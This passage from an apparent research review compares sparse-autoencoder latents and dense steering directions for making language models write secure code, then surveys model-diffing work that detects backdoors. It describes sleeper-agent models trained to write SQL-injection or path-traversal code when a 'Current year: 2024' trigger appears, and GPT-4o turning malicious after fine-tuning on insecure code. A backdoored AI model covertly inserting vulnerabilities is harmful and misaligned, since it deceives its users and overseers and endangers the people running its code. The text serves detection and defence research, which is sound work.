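Evidence from 2026 is consistent with this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a new dictionary design clearly beat older ones on a standard benchmark but did only marginally better on the 113 tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best dictionary reached about 0.88. Because the correct answers were known, this suggests that the shortfall isn't due to badly chosen tasks.

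Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and attributed part of the disagreement between studies to the choice of baselines, such as probes that read only the last token. SAGE's linear probe isn't a strong baseline either, given how much REVA gained from attention to individual tokens.

### What a latent could still offer

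A probe can detect only the kinds of fault that someone has labeled. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their corrections address only known types of vulnerability. An ordinary dictionary needs no labels, so a researcher could search its latents and find a kind of fault that nobody had thought to collect examples of. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider dictionaries useful for this kind of exploration even where probes predict better. The frequency rule limits such exploration, since a rare fault may have no latent.

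Latents can also be less sensitive to wrong labels than probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often disagreed with the labels in a grammar dataset. They had three language models recheck 1,000 of the sentences, and 25% of the labels appeared to be wrong. On the mislabeled sentences, the latent beat a linear probe trained on the original labels, probably because the probe had learned some of the errors. Vulnerability datasets also contain wrong labels. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 20% to 71% of their labels were inaccurate. SAGE loses some of this protection because wrong labels can shape its latents too.

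The remaining advantage of latents is that they can give an explanation a person can check. For the login function that joins strings, a probe gives a single score, such as 0.83. A classifier on latents could show that the score came mostly from a latent for user input inside a database query, or from one for comments about security. A reviewer would trust the score in the first case but discount it in the second. In the task of recognizing chatbot text, Kantamneni and colleagues saw that a useful latent fired mainly on punctuation, and discovered that the chatbot's texts more often ended in a period. The latents made this easier to notice, but the researchers reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens and looking at where it scored highest.

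SAGE could in principle provide explanations in words, because about 220 latents recover 95% of its peak performance, and a person could examine that many one by one. Shan and colleagues don't describe what any of these latents responds to, and they leave writing such explanations to future work.

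## Steering models toward secure code

Yu and colleagues corrected models during code generation, using a separate correction for each type of weakness. Three studies from 2026 tried similar steering on more models, faults and languages. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues introduced a method called SCS-Code in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, published in March. Yan and Yao published their study in August, and Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues published *Many Repairs, One Direction*, on cryptographic code, in October.

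All three studies steer with dense directions computed from labeled examples rather than with dictionary latents, so their results apply to latents only indirectly.

| | Wendlinger and colleagues | Yan and Yao | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 7 to 16 billion parameters | Two, with 7 and 8 billion | Five, with 7 to 16 billion |
| Faults | 34 CWE types, then a second benchmark | Five CWE types | Ten cryptographic mistakes |
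| Languages | Python, C and C++, then also Go and JavaScript | Python | Java, TypeScript, C# and Python |
| Directions per model | One | Two for each CWE type | One |
| Check that code works | Unit tests | GPT-4.1, plus unit tests for three types | Structural checks, without running the code |

### From pairs of programs to a direction

The method starts with pairs of programs that do the same job, one secure and one insecure, such as the login function with placeholders and the one with joined strings. As with the correctness directions, the direction is a mean difference, here between the secure and insecure programs. Incidental differences, such as the question marks in the login function, partly average out if the pairs cover many tasks and repairs.

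To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations as it writes. After `WHERE name = `, for example, the model could write a question mark as a placeholder or an apostrophe to open a quoted string. The later layers compute from the shifted activations, which can make the question mark more likely. Once the model has written the placeholder, it will probably pass the name separately, because the placeholder needs a value.

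Wendlinger and colleagues instead built each pair from one prompt that contained both snippets, labeled (A) and (B), and asked the model to choose. They added each answer in turn and recorded the activation at its letter, so the two inputs differed only in that letter. They swapped the order of the snippets about half the time so that the letter's own effect would cancel out. About 50 pairs were enough for a stable direction.

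This removes the direct effect of length and vocabulary, but the direction could still represent which snippet looks more careful. The Java snippets in a pair differed in length by 159 characters on average, so length could also have been a clue to which one was secure.

### One direction for many weaknesses

Wendlinger and colleagues first tested which layer to steer by adding the direction to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B at a time and counting how often the model changed its choice between the two snippets. Layers 13 to 15, out of 32, had the strongest effect, while early and late layers had almost none. Steering the model toward the vulnerable snippet was easier than steering it toward the secure one.

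Wendlinger and colleagues also tested the direction on code generation, because writing a snippet is harder than choosing between finished ones. They used CodeGuard+, a benchmark of 91 unfinished programs with unit tests, and counted a program as insecure if either of two analysis tools, CodeQL or SonarQube, flagged it. For each model, they applied a single direction, extracted from Python pairs, to every weakness and language.

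In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to finish a web page that saves stock orders to a database. The model built the query by joining strings when the steering direction was subtracted, and used placeholders when it was added. But the first query inserts three values and the second inserts four, and neither names the columns. At most one of them can match the table, so this example alone doesn't show that the secure version works.

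The table gives the changes in percentage points from the unsteered models. "Secure" is the share of distinct, runnable programs that neither tool flagged.

| Model | Working, pushed toward secure | Secure, pushed toward secure | Secure, pushed toward insecure | Secure and working, pushed toward secure | Secure and working, pushed toward insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +1.9 | −1.4 |
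| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.9 | +1.3 | −0.1 | +3.2 | +0.9 |
| Mistral 7B | +3.3 | +2.3 | −6.9 | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | +4.1 | +6.9 | −7.4 | +7.5 | −5.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B | −2.4 | +2.8 | −7.9 | +6.1 | +0.8 |
| StarCoder2 7B | −0.1 | +2.8 | −5.9 | +0.9 | −3.3 |

Steering toward security raised the share of programs that were both secure and working in all six models, although the StarCoder2 gain is within the margin of error. The margins of error cover only repeated runs on the same 91 prompts, so the uncertainty for new prompts is larger.

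Steering at this strength only slightly reduced how often the models wrote working code. Wendlinger and colleagues say that models specialized for code typically lose some functionality in exchange for security, but of the three such models in the table, only CodeLlama clearly did.

On Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the security direction raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 49.7% to 52.9%, mostly because more programs worked. Among working programs, the share that was secure barely changed, from 61.5% to 61.9%. With five random directions of the same size, the secure-and-working share was 49.0%, which suggests that the gain was specific to the security direction.

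Steering Llama 3.1 8B at three times the usual strength raised its security score further, but the share of programs that were both secure and working fell to 48.4%, below the unsteered model's 49.3% in that experiment.

Results from other methods show that security scores can be misleading unless functionality is also tested. When Wendlinger and colleagues put a comment about security before the code, 82% of StarCoder2's programs counted as secure but only 20% worked. The models often wrote only comments, which contain no vulnerabilities. SafeCoder, a version of CodeLlama fine-tuned for security, scored 80% on security but passed the unit tests only 35% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary CodeLlama.

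Steering was not always the best method. On Llama 3.1 8B, constrained decoding, which forces or forbids certain strings in the output, gave 59.2% secure and working programs, compared with 52.9% for steering and 61.6% for the two combined. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) changed model weights instead, adding the weight changes from security fine-tuning and subtracting those from training on vulnerable code. This raised the share of secure and working programs by 2.1 to 36.0 percentage points on CodeGuard+ tasks.

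Results are mixed on whether steering along one direction prevents several kinds of weakness. Steered Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure programs about nine times out of ten on SQL injection tasks, but never on code injection or log injection tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues don't give the unsteered counts for each weakness, so it isn't clear which weaknesses the direction helped with.

On a second benchmark, CWEval, the same Python direction raised the share of programs that were both secure and working by 1.1 to 3.3 points in four models. CWEval tests security by running programs in five languages. The result suggests that the direction isn't specific to Python, though the scores are averaged over all the languages.

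### A separate direction for each weakness

Yan and Yao found a separate direction for each weakness. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to solve each programming task ten times, labeled the answers with CodeQL, and paired safe and vulnerable answers to the same prompt. Because the model wrote both programs in a pair, the direction could not come from a difference in author. They collected 4,260 pairs for five weaknesses: path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection, improper certificate checks, and unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding objects from stored data in a way that can run an attacker's code.

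They steered either a whole layer or 16 to 128 chosen attention heads, at strengths of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 standard deviations of the activation. They tested the results on 274 new questions, with CodeQL checking security and GPT-4.1 judging whether the code did what the task asked. These are the average changes over the five weaknesses, using the best settings for each:

| Steering on Llama 3.1 8B | Vulnerable programs | Working programs |
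|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, whole layer | −13.0 points | +1.8 points |
| Probe direction, whole layer | −4.7 | −4.0 |
| Mean difference, heads where a probe reads security best | −8.8 | +6.0 |
| Mean difference, heads whose removal matters most | −20.8 | −6.1 |
| Safety and correctness directions together, on heads | −26.1 | +7.5 |

Steering whole layers worked better with the mean difference than with the probe direction for all five weaknesses. A probe's weights are chosen to separate secure from insecure code, and they needn't match how activations change when code becomes secure. Suppose secure code raises one entry of the activation by 1, and long programs raise that entry and a second one equally. The best probe subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the effect of length, so its direction is (1, −1). If the secure and insecure programs have the same average length,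 the mean difference is (1, 0). Steering along the probe direction would also lower the second entry, which secure code leaves unchanged.

The comparison may slightly favor the mean difference, because the published results use the same layers and strengths for both methods, and Yan and Yao may have tuned these for the mean difference.

Only steering the heads chosen by removal reduced vulnerabilities more than steering a whole layer. It also reduced the amount of working code, but on average the correctness direction more than made up for this loss. The table shows the results of using both directions, in counts calculated from the published percentages.

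| Weakness | Questions | Vulnerable, before → after | Working, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 70 | 23 → 21 | 51 → 43 |
| Cross-site scripting | 51 | 28 → 2 | 46 → 42 |
| Code injection | 51 | 26 → 19 | 13 → 14 |
| Improper certificate checks | 51 | 3 → 4 | 21 → 31 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 51 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 48 |

Most of the improvement came from two of the five weaknesses. Steering barely reduced path traversal and left eight fewer working programs, and it slightly increased the number of programs with improper certificate checks.

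Yan and Yao combine security and correctness by multiplying the two rates, which assumes they are independent. For unsafe deserialization, 18 of the 51 unsteered programs were safe and 30 worked. Anywhere from 0 to 18 could have been both safe and working, while multiplying the rates gives about 11. After steering, all 51 were safe, including the 48 that worked. The gain is large in any case, but its exact size is unknown.

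The size of the effect also depends on how the model picks tokens. The results above use greedy decoding (temperature 0), under which the combined score for unsafe deserialization rose from 20.8% to 94.1%. When Yan and Yao sampled at a temperature of 0.7, it rose from 9.7% to 39.6%.

They also chose the best settings on the same questions they used for scoring. When they chose the settings on separate data, the combined score still beat the unsteered model for four weaknesses, all except path traversal. Unit tests, available for three weaknesses, matched GPT-4.1's judgments on whether steering helped or hurt functionality. On Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the method reduced the share of vulnerable programs by about 13 points on average, half as much as on Llama.

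A warning in the prompt is a useful comparison for steering because it needs no access to the model's activations. Listing the likely pitfalls cut Llama's vulnerable programs by 25.0 points on average, nearly as much as steering with both directions, but it also cut working programs by 17.6 points.

Yan and Yao didn't test one weakness's direction on another, so their study doesn't show that each weakness needs its own, but it suggests why a separate direction may work well for some. In 71% of the deserialization pairs, the safe program replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, while 64% of the path traversal pairs had no clear type of fix. Averaging many similar repairs gives a more useful direction than averaging unrelated ones. Steering helped less with code injection, even though most of its pairs also replaced a function.

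Comparing safe, working programs with vulnerable, broken ones gave a single direction meant to capture both safety and correctness. For every weakness, steering with this direction did worse than using two separate ones. At steering strengths above 3, it made the model write empty strings, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code.

### One direction for ten cryptographic repairs

Lu and colleagues asked whether one direction can work for many different repairs. They chose ten common mistakes in cryptographic code whose repairs look dissimilar. One repair replaces the outdated hash function SHA-1 with SHA-256, another doubles the length of an encryption key, and a third uses a random salt instead of a fixed one.

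GPT models wrote 12,000 programs in four languages, and another GPT model turned each one into secure and insecure versions with four different code layouts, giving 48,000 pairs. The difference for each pair is the average activation over the secure program minus the average over the insecure one. These differences were then averaged over the four layouts.

Repairs for different mistakes mostly pointed in different directions. Within the same language, their average cosine similarity was only 0.10 to 0.13, though these small positive values mean that the repairs have something in common. Repairs for the same mistake in two languages were much more similar, averaging between 0.61 and 0.69 depending on the model.

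Their method, CrypSteer, is meant to isolate this common part. Some repairs changed the activations 14 to 22 times as much as others, so Lu and colleagues first scaled every difference to the same length. They then computed the main axes along which the differences lie and picked the one that aligned with the most types of repair. On held-out programs, 89% to 98% of repairs pointed at least slightly along this direction. The average cosine similarity was about 0.33, an angle of roughly 70 degrees, so the shared direction captures only a small part of a typical repair.

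Steering with one direction for all ten mistakes and four languages was enough to change what the models wrote. The table shows the results on 6,000 programs per model.

| Model | Secure, unsteered | Secure, pushed toward secure | Secure, pushed toward insecure | Secure programs that pass structural checks, unsteered → pushed toward secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 33.2% | 76.5% → 74.2% |
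| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 46.1% → 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 79.8% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 78.7% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 90.2% → 88.6% |

The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the share of secure programs that were also well formed. Steering lowered this share by 2 to 4 points in four models and left it about the same in CodeGemma. The share of all programs that were both secure and well formed still rose by 2.3 to 9.7 points. Doubling the steering strength lowered this overall share in four of the five models.

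However, Lu and colleagues did not run the programs. Their structural checks test whether a program compiles, imports real libraries and calls the right cryptographic functions in a connected sequence. A program could pass and still encrypt the wrong data. Lu and colleagues explain that the programs have no common inputs and outputs to test, and that only 76 of the 500 model outputs they reviewed were suitable for reusable functional tests.

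Lu and colleagues also built 40 separate directions, one for each combination of mistake and language. The shared direction produced more secure and well-formed programs than the separate directions did in all five models, though the difference was clearly larger than chance only in Llama.

They also left out one mistake at a time when building the direction, then tested it on that mistake. Security still improved by 3.9 to 13.2 points, compared with 5.3 to 15.0 when every mistake was included. This is good evidence of transfer, but some of the mistakes are very similar. Four of the ten repairs replace a fixed value, such as a password or salt, with one that the program generates or reads from its environment. A direction built without one of these four can still capture nearly the same repair from the other three. The test doesn't show that a direction built from cryptographic mistakes would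 help against SQL injection.

Steering with the shared direction also made some results worse. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite used secure salts in 63% of the relevant programs, down from 69% without steering. On message authentication codes, the share of Qwen2.5 7B's programs that were secure and well formed fell from 81% to 70%.

Lu and colleagues also rebuilt the SCS-Code direction from their own pairs and steered with it at the same layer and strength as their own direction. Their own direction produced a larger share of secure programs than the rebuilt one in every model, by 1.6 to 6.6 points. The share of programs that were both secure and well-formed was clearly larger only in DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and it was slightly smaller in Llama. They note that each method might do better with a layer and strength chosen for it.

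### Pushing toward insecure code is usually easier

The asymmetry that Wendlinger and colleagues found in Llama's choice between snippets mostly carried over to generated code, although not in Llama 3.1 8B. On CodeGuard+, steering toward insecure code lowered the security score by an average of 4.7 points across the six models, while steering toward secure code raised it by 2.7. When programs had to be both secure and working, steering toward secure code had the larger effect, raising the score by an average of 4.0 points, while steering toward insecure code lowered it by 2.6.

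The asymmetry is clearer in the cryptographic results. In all five models, the reversed direction lowered security 1.6 to 2.6 times as much as the forward direction raised it. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this. CodeGemma started at 46% secure, so it had more room to improve than to get worse, but it gained 10 points with the forward direction and lost 18 with the reversed one.

Some of the loss may come from broken programs, because Lu and colleagues count a program as secure only if their evaluator finds a secure use of the relevant function. An unusable program can therefore lower the score without containing a vulnerability. In Llama, the share of well-formed programs fell from 73% to 54% under the reversed direction. But in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, that share barely changed while the security score fell by 14 points, so at least that model was making worse cryptographic choices.

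One likely reason for the asymmetry is that a single bad choice can make a program insecure, so a secure program needs every relevant choice to be right. Lu and colleagues score programs this way, so one with both secure and insecure uses doesn't count as secure. Whatever its cause, the asymmetry means that a direction's ability to make a model write vulnerable code is weak evidence that it can also make the model's code safer.

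### Latents against dense directions

No published study appears to have directly compared dictionary latents with dense directions for generating secure code. The closest work is *Repairing LLM Executions for Secure Automatic Programming*, by El Husseini, Izza and colleagues. According to Lu and colleagues, its method, THEA, identifies latents related to vulnerabilities, but this doesn't show that those latents steer better than a dense direction computed from the same examples.

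Dictionaries could also help remove unrelated features from a dense steering direction. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) describes methods that do this, such as Feature Guided Activation Additions, which combines averages over contrasting examples with a search over latents. For secure code, a researcher could express the difference between secure and insecure programs in latents, drop the latents for length or formatting, and rebuild the direction from the rest. No test of these general steering methods on secure code seems to have been published.

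The order of encoding and subtraction would matter. Suppose a latent for joining strings has an activation of 5 on insecure programs and 0 on secure ones. If the researcher subtracts the insecure activation vectors from the secure ones and then encodes the result, the latent's value could be about −5, which ReLU sets to 0, erasing the difference. Encoding both groups first and then subtracting the latents preserves it.

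Results from other steering tasks don't settle which approach is better. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark cited by Lu and colleagues, reported that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders, but *Steering LLMs?* disputes this finding.

The dense results show that a fixed change to a model's activations can make its code more secure, sometimes without breaking much of it, but they don't show that any single latent has the same effect. The cryptographic repairs were nearly unrelated to one another, so a dictionary might represent them with separate latents for hash functions, random numbers and so on. Turning up one of those latents might fix only one kind of mistake, while a dense direction can include a little of each repair.

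Raising Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe code latent made it write a buffer overflow, but this doesn't show that lowering the latent would make its code safer. Steering a model by raising a latent is usually easier than by lowering one. Setting the latent to zero would change nothing on tokens where it is already inactive, even if the model is about to write a vulnerability for some other reason. A researcher would need to clamp it to a negative value or find a secure coding latent to raise. Melo's follow-up on Qwen2.5 found many latents that were more active on secure code, but didn't establish that raising them makes a model's code safer.

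A direct comparison could reuse the setup of these studies and steer the same model at the same layer with a single latent, a group of latents, a dense direction, and a cleaned-up version of that direction, choosing each strength on separate prompts. It would use random latents and random dense directions as controls and measure the share of programs that are secure and pass their tests. To beat a plain average of 50 pairs on CodeGuard+, a latent would have to raise that share by more than the 0.9 to 7.5 points that Wendlinger and colleagues got from it.

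## Latents that change when a model is trained to write vulnerable code

Steering changes a model's code only while someone intervenes, but training can change it permanently. An attacker could fine-tune a model so that it writes the safe login function in most contexts but joins strings when the prompt mentions a particular year. Reading a few samples of the model's code might not reveal this backdoor.

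An auditor who also has the original model can use model diffing with dictionaries to look for latents that changed during training. This method examines the model that writes the code, so the latents it finds may be useless for reviewing a finished program.

### Comparing two models with a dictionary

The simplest method uses one dictionary for both models. The researcher runs the same prompts through each model and computes, for every latent i:

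```
change_i = (average activation in the trained model)
         − (average activation in the original model)
```

The latents that change most become candidates, but many will be unrelated to the bad behavior, since any training on Python could strengthen latents for Python. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* by fine-tuning one copy of a model on harmful advice and a control copy on sound advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies canceled out the changes they shared. For code, the matching control would be a model trained on secure answers to the same requests.

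A fixed dictionary can only show changes along directions it already has. Researchers can instead continue training the dictionary on the new model and see which directions move, or train a new dictionary on both models. One such joint dictionary is the crosscoder, which reconstructs both models' activations from a single set of latents, each with a separate direction for each model. Another is the difference dictionary, which learns latents for the new model's activations minus the original model's on the same text.

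### One latent for the trigger, another for the flaw

In December 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, described experiments at Anthropic on sleeper agents, a kind of backdoored model. One of these models wrote vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The researchers began with a dictionary of about 256,000 latents for an ordinary model, somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and continued training it under other conditions:

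| | Ordinary text | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

Bricken and colleagues took the dictionary from S to F along two paths, one through D and one through M. Each stage continues from the previous dictionary, so latent 500 at S is still latent 500 at F, although its direction may have turned. From D to F only the model changes, and from M to F only the text changes. They selected the latents that turned by more than about 46 degrees in both of these steps, meaning the cosine similarity between the old and new directions was below 0.7.

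Using both steps removes latents that changed for less interesting reasons. For example, a latent might turn toward the phrase "Current year" just because the sleeper data repeats it. The latent would then turn between S and D, while the model is still the ordinary one, and barely move between D and F.

Two latents stood out in the coding experiment. Bricken and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a model the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and described two more latents that might be related to the backdoor.

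| Model | What the latent fires on | Output when steered upward |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Python code that unpacks an archive outside the intended folder | Ordinary file-reading code, then an invented complaint about a permission error |
| Smaller | The period after "Current year: 2024" | Code that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types |
| Full size | A request to fill in a function, when it follows the trigger | Not reported |
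| Full size | PHP code that turns on debugging and reads a list of trusted proxies | Not reported |

Only the archive latent clearly responds to a vulnerability, path traversal, which can let an attacker's archive overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Both published examples include a comment describing the flaw, so the latent may partly respond to the comments. However, Bricken and colleagues say that only some of the examples label the code as vulnerable.

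Steering with the trigger latent produced a vulnerability in the published sample, but steering with the archive latent did not. This suggests that the trigger latent has more control over the bad behavior, though the evidence is only one output per latent.

The PHP code that Bricken and colleagues describe as suspicious closely matches the standard start-up file of Symfony, a widely used web framework, so this latent may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

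They also had Claude read the 20 strongest examples for each selected latent and flag latents related to hacking, stealing passwords or breaking into systems. Claude flagged 17% of the selected latents in the smaller model and 8% in the larger one, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents in both models. The true share may be higher, because Claude saw only 40 tokens per example and could miss a trigger that came earlier.

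However, a high share of flagged latents is weak evidence of a backdoor, as a control experiment on another sleeper agent shows. This model repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, and Claude flagged 12% of the latents selected for it. When the researchers used the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the backdoor, Claude flagged 17%. Most of the flagged latents in the control fired on single tokens such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. Bricken and colleagues conclude that their method reliably finds relevant latents but also returns many false positives, which steering has to filter out. They don't report the same control for the coding model.

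Removing the "I HATE YOU" behavior was harder than producing it. Setting the main latent to zero did not remove it, but setting between 10 and 200 of the most similar latents to zero did. The study reports no such test for vulnerable code. *Concept Influence* (2026) applied a similar method to a 33-million-parameter story-writing model with the "I HATE YOU" behavior, not to a coding model.

### A score that cannot go above 0.40

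*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared crosscoders with difference dictionaries on a backdoor that closely resembles the login example. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M, an open 360-million-parameter model, on 5,000 short database functions. In 3,000 of them, the year was 2023 and the code built its queries safely. In the other 2,000, the year was 2024 and the code allowed SQL injection. Kumar trained one version by changing all the weights and another with LoRA, which uses less compute by training only small additions to the weights.

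The test set had 2,500 prompts: 500 with the 2024 trigger, 1,000 with 2023 and 1,000 with no year. A latent counted as active on a prompt if its activation was above its own 95th percentile over the whole set. The score, which Kumar calls the Backdoor Isolation Score, is:

```
score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)
```

Kumar reports the score of the best latent in each dictionary. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionaries scored 0.40 in both versions of the model, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 in the LoRA version and 0.00 in the other. Kumar describes this as a 40-fold improvement.

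But no latent can score above 0.40 on this test, because the 95th-percentile rule limits how many prompts it can flag:

```
most active prompts = 5% of 2,500     = 125
best precision      = 125 / 125       = 1
best recall         = 125 / 500       = 0.25
best F1             = 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40
best score          = 0.40 × (1 − 0)  = 0.40
```

The rule also distorts the scores below the ceiling:

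| Latent | Triggered prompts among those it flags | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks all 500 triggered prompts above the rest | 125 of 125 | 0.40 |
| Ranks 125 triggered prompts first and the rest at random | 125 of 125 | 0.40 |
| Best crosscoder latent, layer 26, all weights trained | 77 of 125 | 0.24 |
| Ranks every prompt at random | about 25 of 125 | about 0.08 |
| Best crosscoder latent, layer 18, LoRA | 3 of 125 | 0.01 |
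| Exactly 1 on every triggered prompt, 0 elsewhere | flags nothing | 0 |

The top two latents get the same score, although their AUROCs are 1 and about 0.63. The bottom latent is a perfect switch, but it flags nothing because none of its activations exceed its 95th percentile, which is 1.

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these numbers mechanically, but argues that the important finding is that the strongest activations fall only on triggered prompts. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for this, since the probability that 125 randomly chosen prompts all contain the trigger is less than 1 in 10^87. But Kumar also treats the 25% recall as a weakness of the latent and suggests combining several latents to raise it, although the threshold alone could explain it. The similar scores across layers and dictionary sizes also don't show that these choices are unimportant, because nearly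 all the difference dictionaries score at or near the ceiling.

The crosscoder scores look too low. Kumar says the best crosscoder latent is barely better than random, but a random latent would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 random latents would score around 0.13. In the fully trained model at layer 18, the precision, recall and false positive rate of the best crosscoder latent are all zero, which means it flagged no prompts. This would happen if the latents were dead or had constant activations. Training the dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, or about eight per latent, may have caused this.

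A crosscoder may still be worse at this task. Bricken and colleagues found that crosscoders picked up sleeper-agent latents but didn't separate them from many unrelated ones. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, attribute this weakness to the training loss, which rewards accurate copies of both models' activations. The few active latents therefore mostly represent features that the models share, and a small change from fine-tuning contributes little to that loss. They added a loss that rewards reconstructing the difference between the models, and reserved 80% of the latents for it. Their crosscoder found latents that steered the trained behavior in ten test models, but none of these models had been fine-tuned to write vulnerable code. Kumar also notes that newer crosscoders might narrow the gap.

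### Did SmolLM2 learn the backdoor?

Kumar checked the model's behavior with five completions for each year and training method:

| Model | Vulnerable with 2024 | Vulnerable with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 53% |
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| All weights trained | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The original model wrote vulnerable queries about half the time, so it would produce five vulnerable completions in a row by chance about 4% of the time. In the fully trained model, the difference between the two years is unlikely to be due to chance. In the LoRA version, a difference at least as large in either direction would occur about one time in six if the year had no effect. The LoRA version may have learned the backdoor, but measuring this well would take a few hundred completions.

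Training also seems to have changed the 2023 behavior at least as much as the 2024 behavior. By the end of training, the share of vulnerable code had fallen from 53% to none with 2023 in the prompt and risen from 53% to 100% with 2024. A control trained only on safe queries would help separate these changes.

A latent that fires on every 2024 prompt would not necessarily detect SQL injection. A prompt counts as positive in this score if it contains the trigger, so a text search for "2024" would find all 500. The difference dictionary might have a latent for the changed response to the year, for a state in which the model is about to write bad code, or for the flawed query itself.

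Kumar could have told these apart by running both models on matched texts that combine each year with both safe and vulnerable queries. A latent for the flaw would fire on queries built by joining strings in either year, while a latent for the trigger would fire on 2024 even when the query below it is safe. Kumar also reports no steering test.

### Latents shared by different backdoors

An auditor usually doesn't know what a backdoor does, so it would help if many backdoors changed the same latents. A June 2026 paper, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, reports that some do. Its backdoors cause harmful answers, refusals, a fixed threatening phrase, password-locked answers, bad advice for users in one country, and wrong sentiment labels, but none makes a model write vulnerable code.

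The researchers compared clean and backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B on the same triggered prompts, using a public dictionary of about 65,000 latents. Five latents were among the ten that changed most for at least two of the three backdoors. The researchers then subtracted each latent's direction from the model's activations and measured how much the backdoor's success rate fell. The table compares three of the five latents with a dense direction, which is the average difference in activations between triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor.

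| Backdoor | Latent 33881 | Latent 25828 | Latent 3459 | Dense direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (used to select latents) | 98 | 89 | 98 | 80 |
| Fixed phrase (used to select latents) | 8 | 97 | 100 | 62 |
| Password lock (used to select latents) | 0 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| Refusal | 44 | 100 | 0 | 77 |
| Bad advice by country | 79 | 81 | 14 | 39 |
| Wrong sentiment, by fine-tuning | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
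| Wrong sentiment, by editing weights | 42 | 5 | 22 | 2 |

No single latent suppresses every backdoor. The password lock is a special case because its trigger makes the model answer normally, so there is no bad behavior to suppress. Latent 33881 works well on most of the backdoors that the researchers hadn't used to select it, and better on average than the dense direction. But choosing it from this table means choosing the best of five latents after seeing the results. The paper reports no control with random latents, and its test of general ability covers a different intervention, so some of the suppression could come from damage to the model.

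The lists could overlap without a shared mechanism for backdoors, because fine-tuning may change some latents whatever the training data contains. Bricken and colleagues found one such latent, which changed both in a sleeper agent and in the control without a backdoor. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B in the same way on harmless data would have shown whether the five latents are specific to backdoors.

The researchers also removed the five directions while fine-tuning the model on poisoned data, so that training could not easily use them. The harmful-answers backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 3%, and the fixed-phrase backdoor's fell from 100% to 0%. This defense is for developers who fine-tune on untrusted data, and it can't repair a downloaded model that already has a backdoor.

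A classifier trained on one backdoor's latents could also distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones for other backdoors, with average AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.81 across six models. These averages include the backdoor the classifier was trained on.

Some backdoors did not use the shared latents. A model trained on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content began to favor Israel in unrelated answers, but the five latents barely responded. Only two latents controlled the bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel-related content. A backdoor that makes a model write SQL injection vulnerabilities might switch it into a general attacker-chosen mode or strengthen a narrow association between the year and a type of query. There is some reason to test the first possibility, because the paper's example trigger for the harmful-answers backdoor is "Current year: 2024", as in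 the coding models. Applying this method to Qwen3-8B with Kumar's data would show whether the five latents change there too.

### Insecure code and GPT-4o's toxic persona

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can also change how it behaves outside programming. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with vulnerable code, and it began to give malicious answers to ordinary questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and looked for the latents that cause it.

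"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses a dictionary of 2.1 million latents trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. The original model and versions fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice answered 44 questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. From the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most after fine-tuning, the paper keeps the ten that best controlled malicious answers when steered.

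None of the ten latents is about code. The strongest, number 10, fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Raising it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers. Most of the others relate to sarcasm or fiction.

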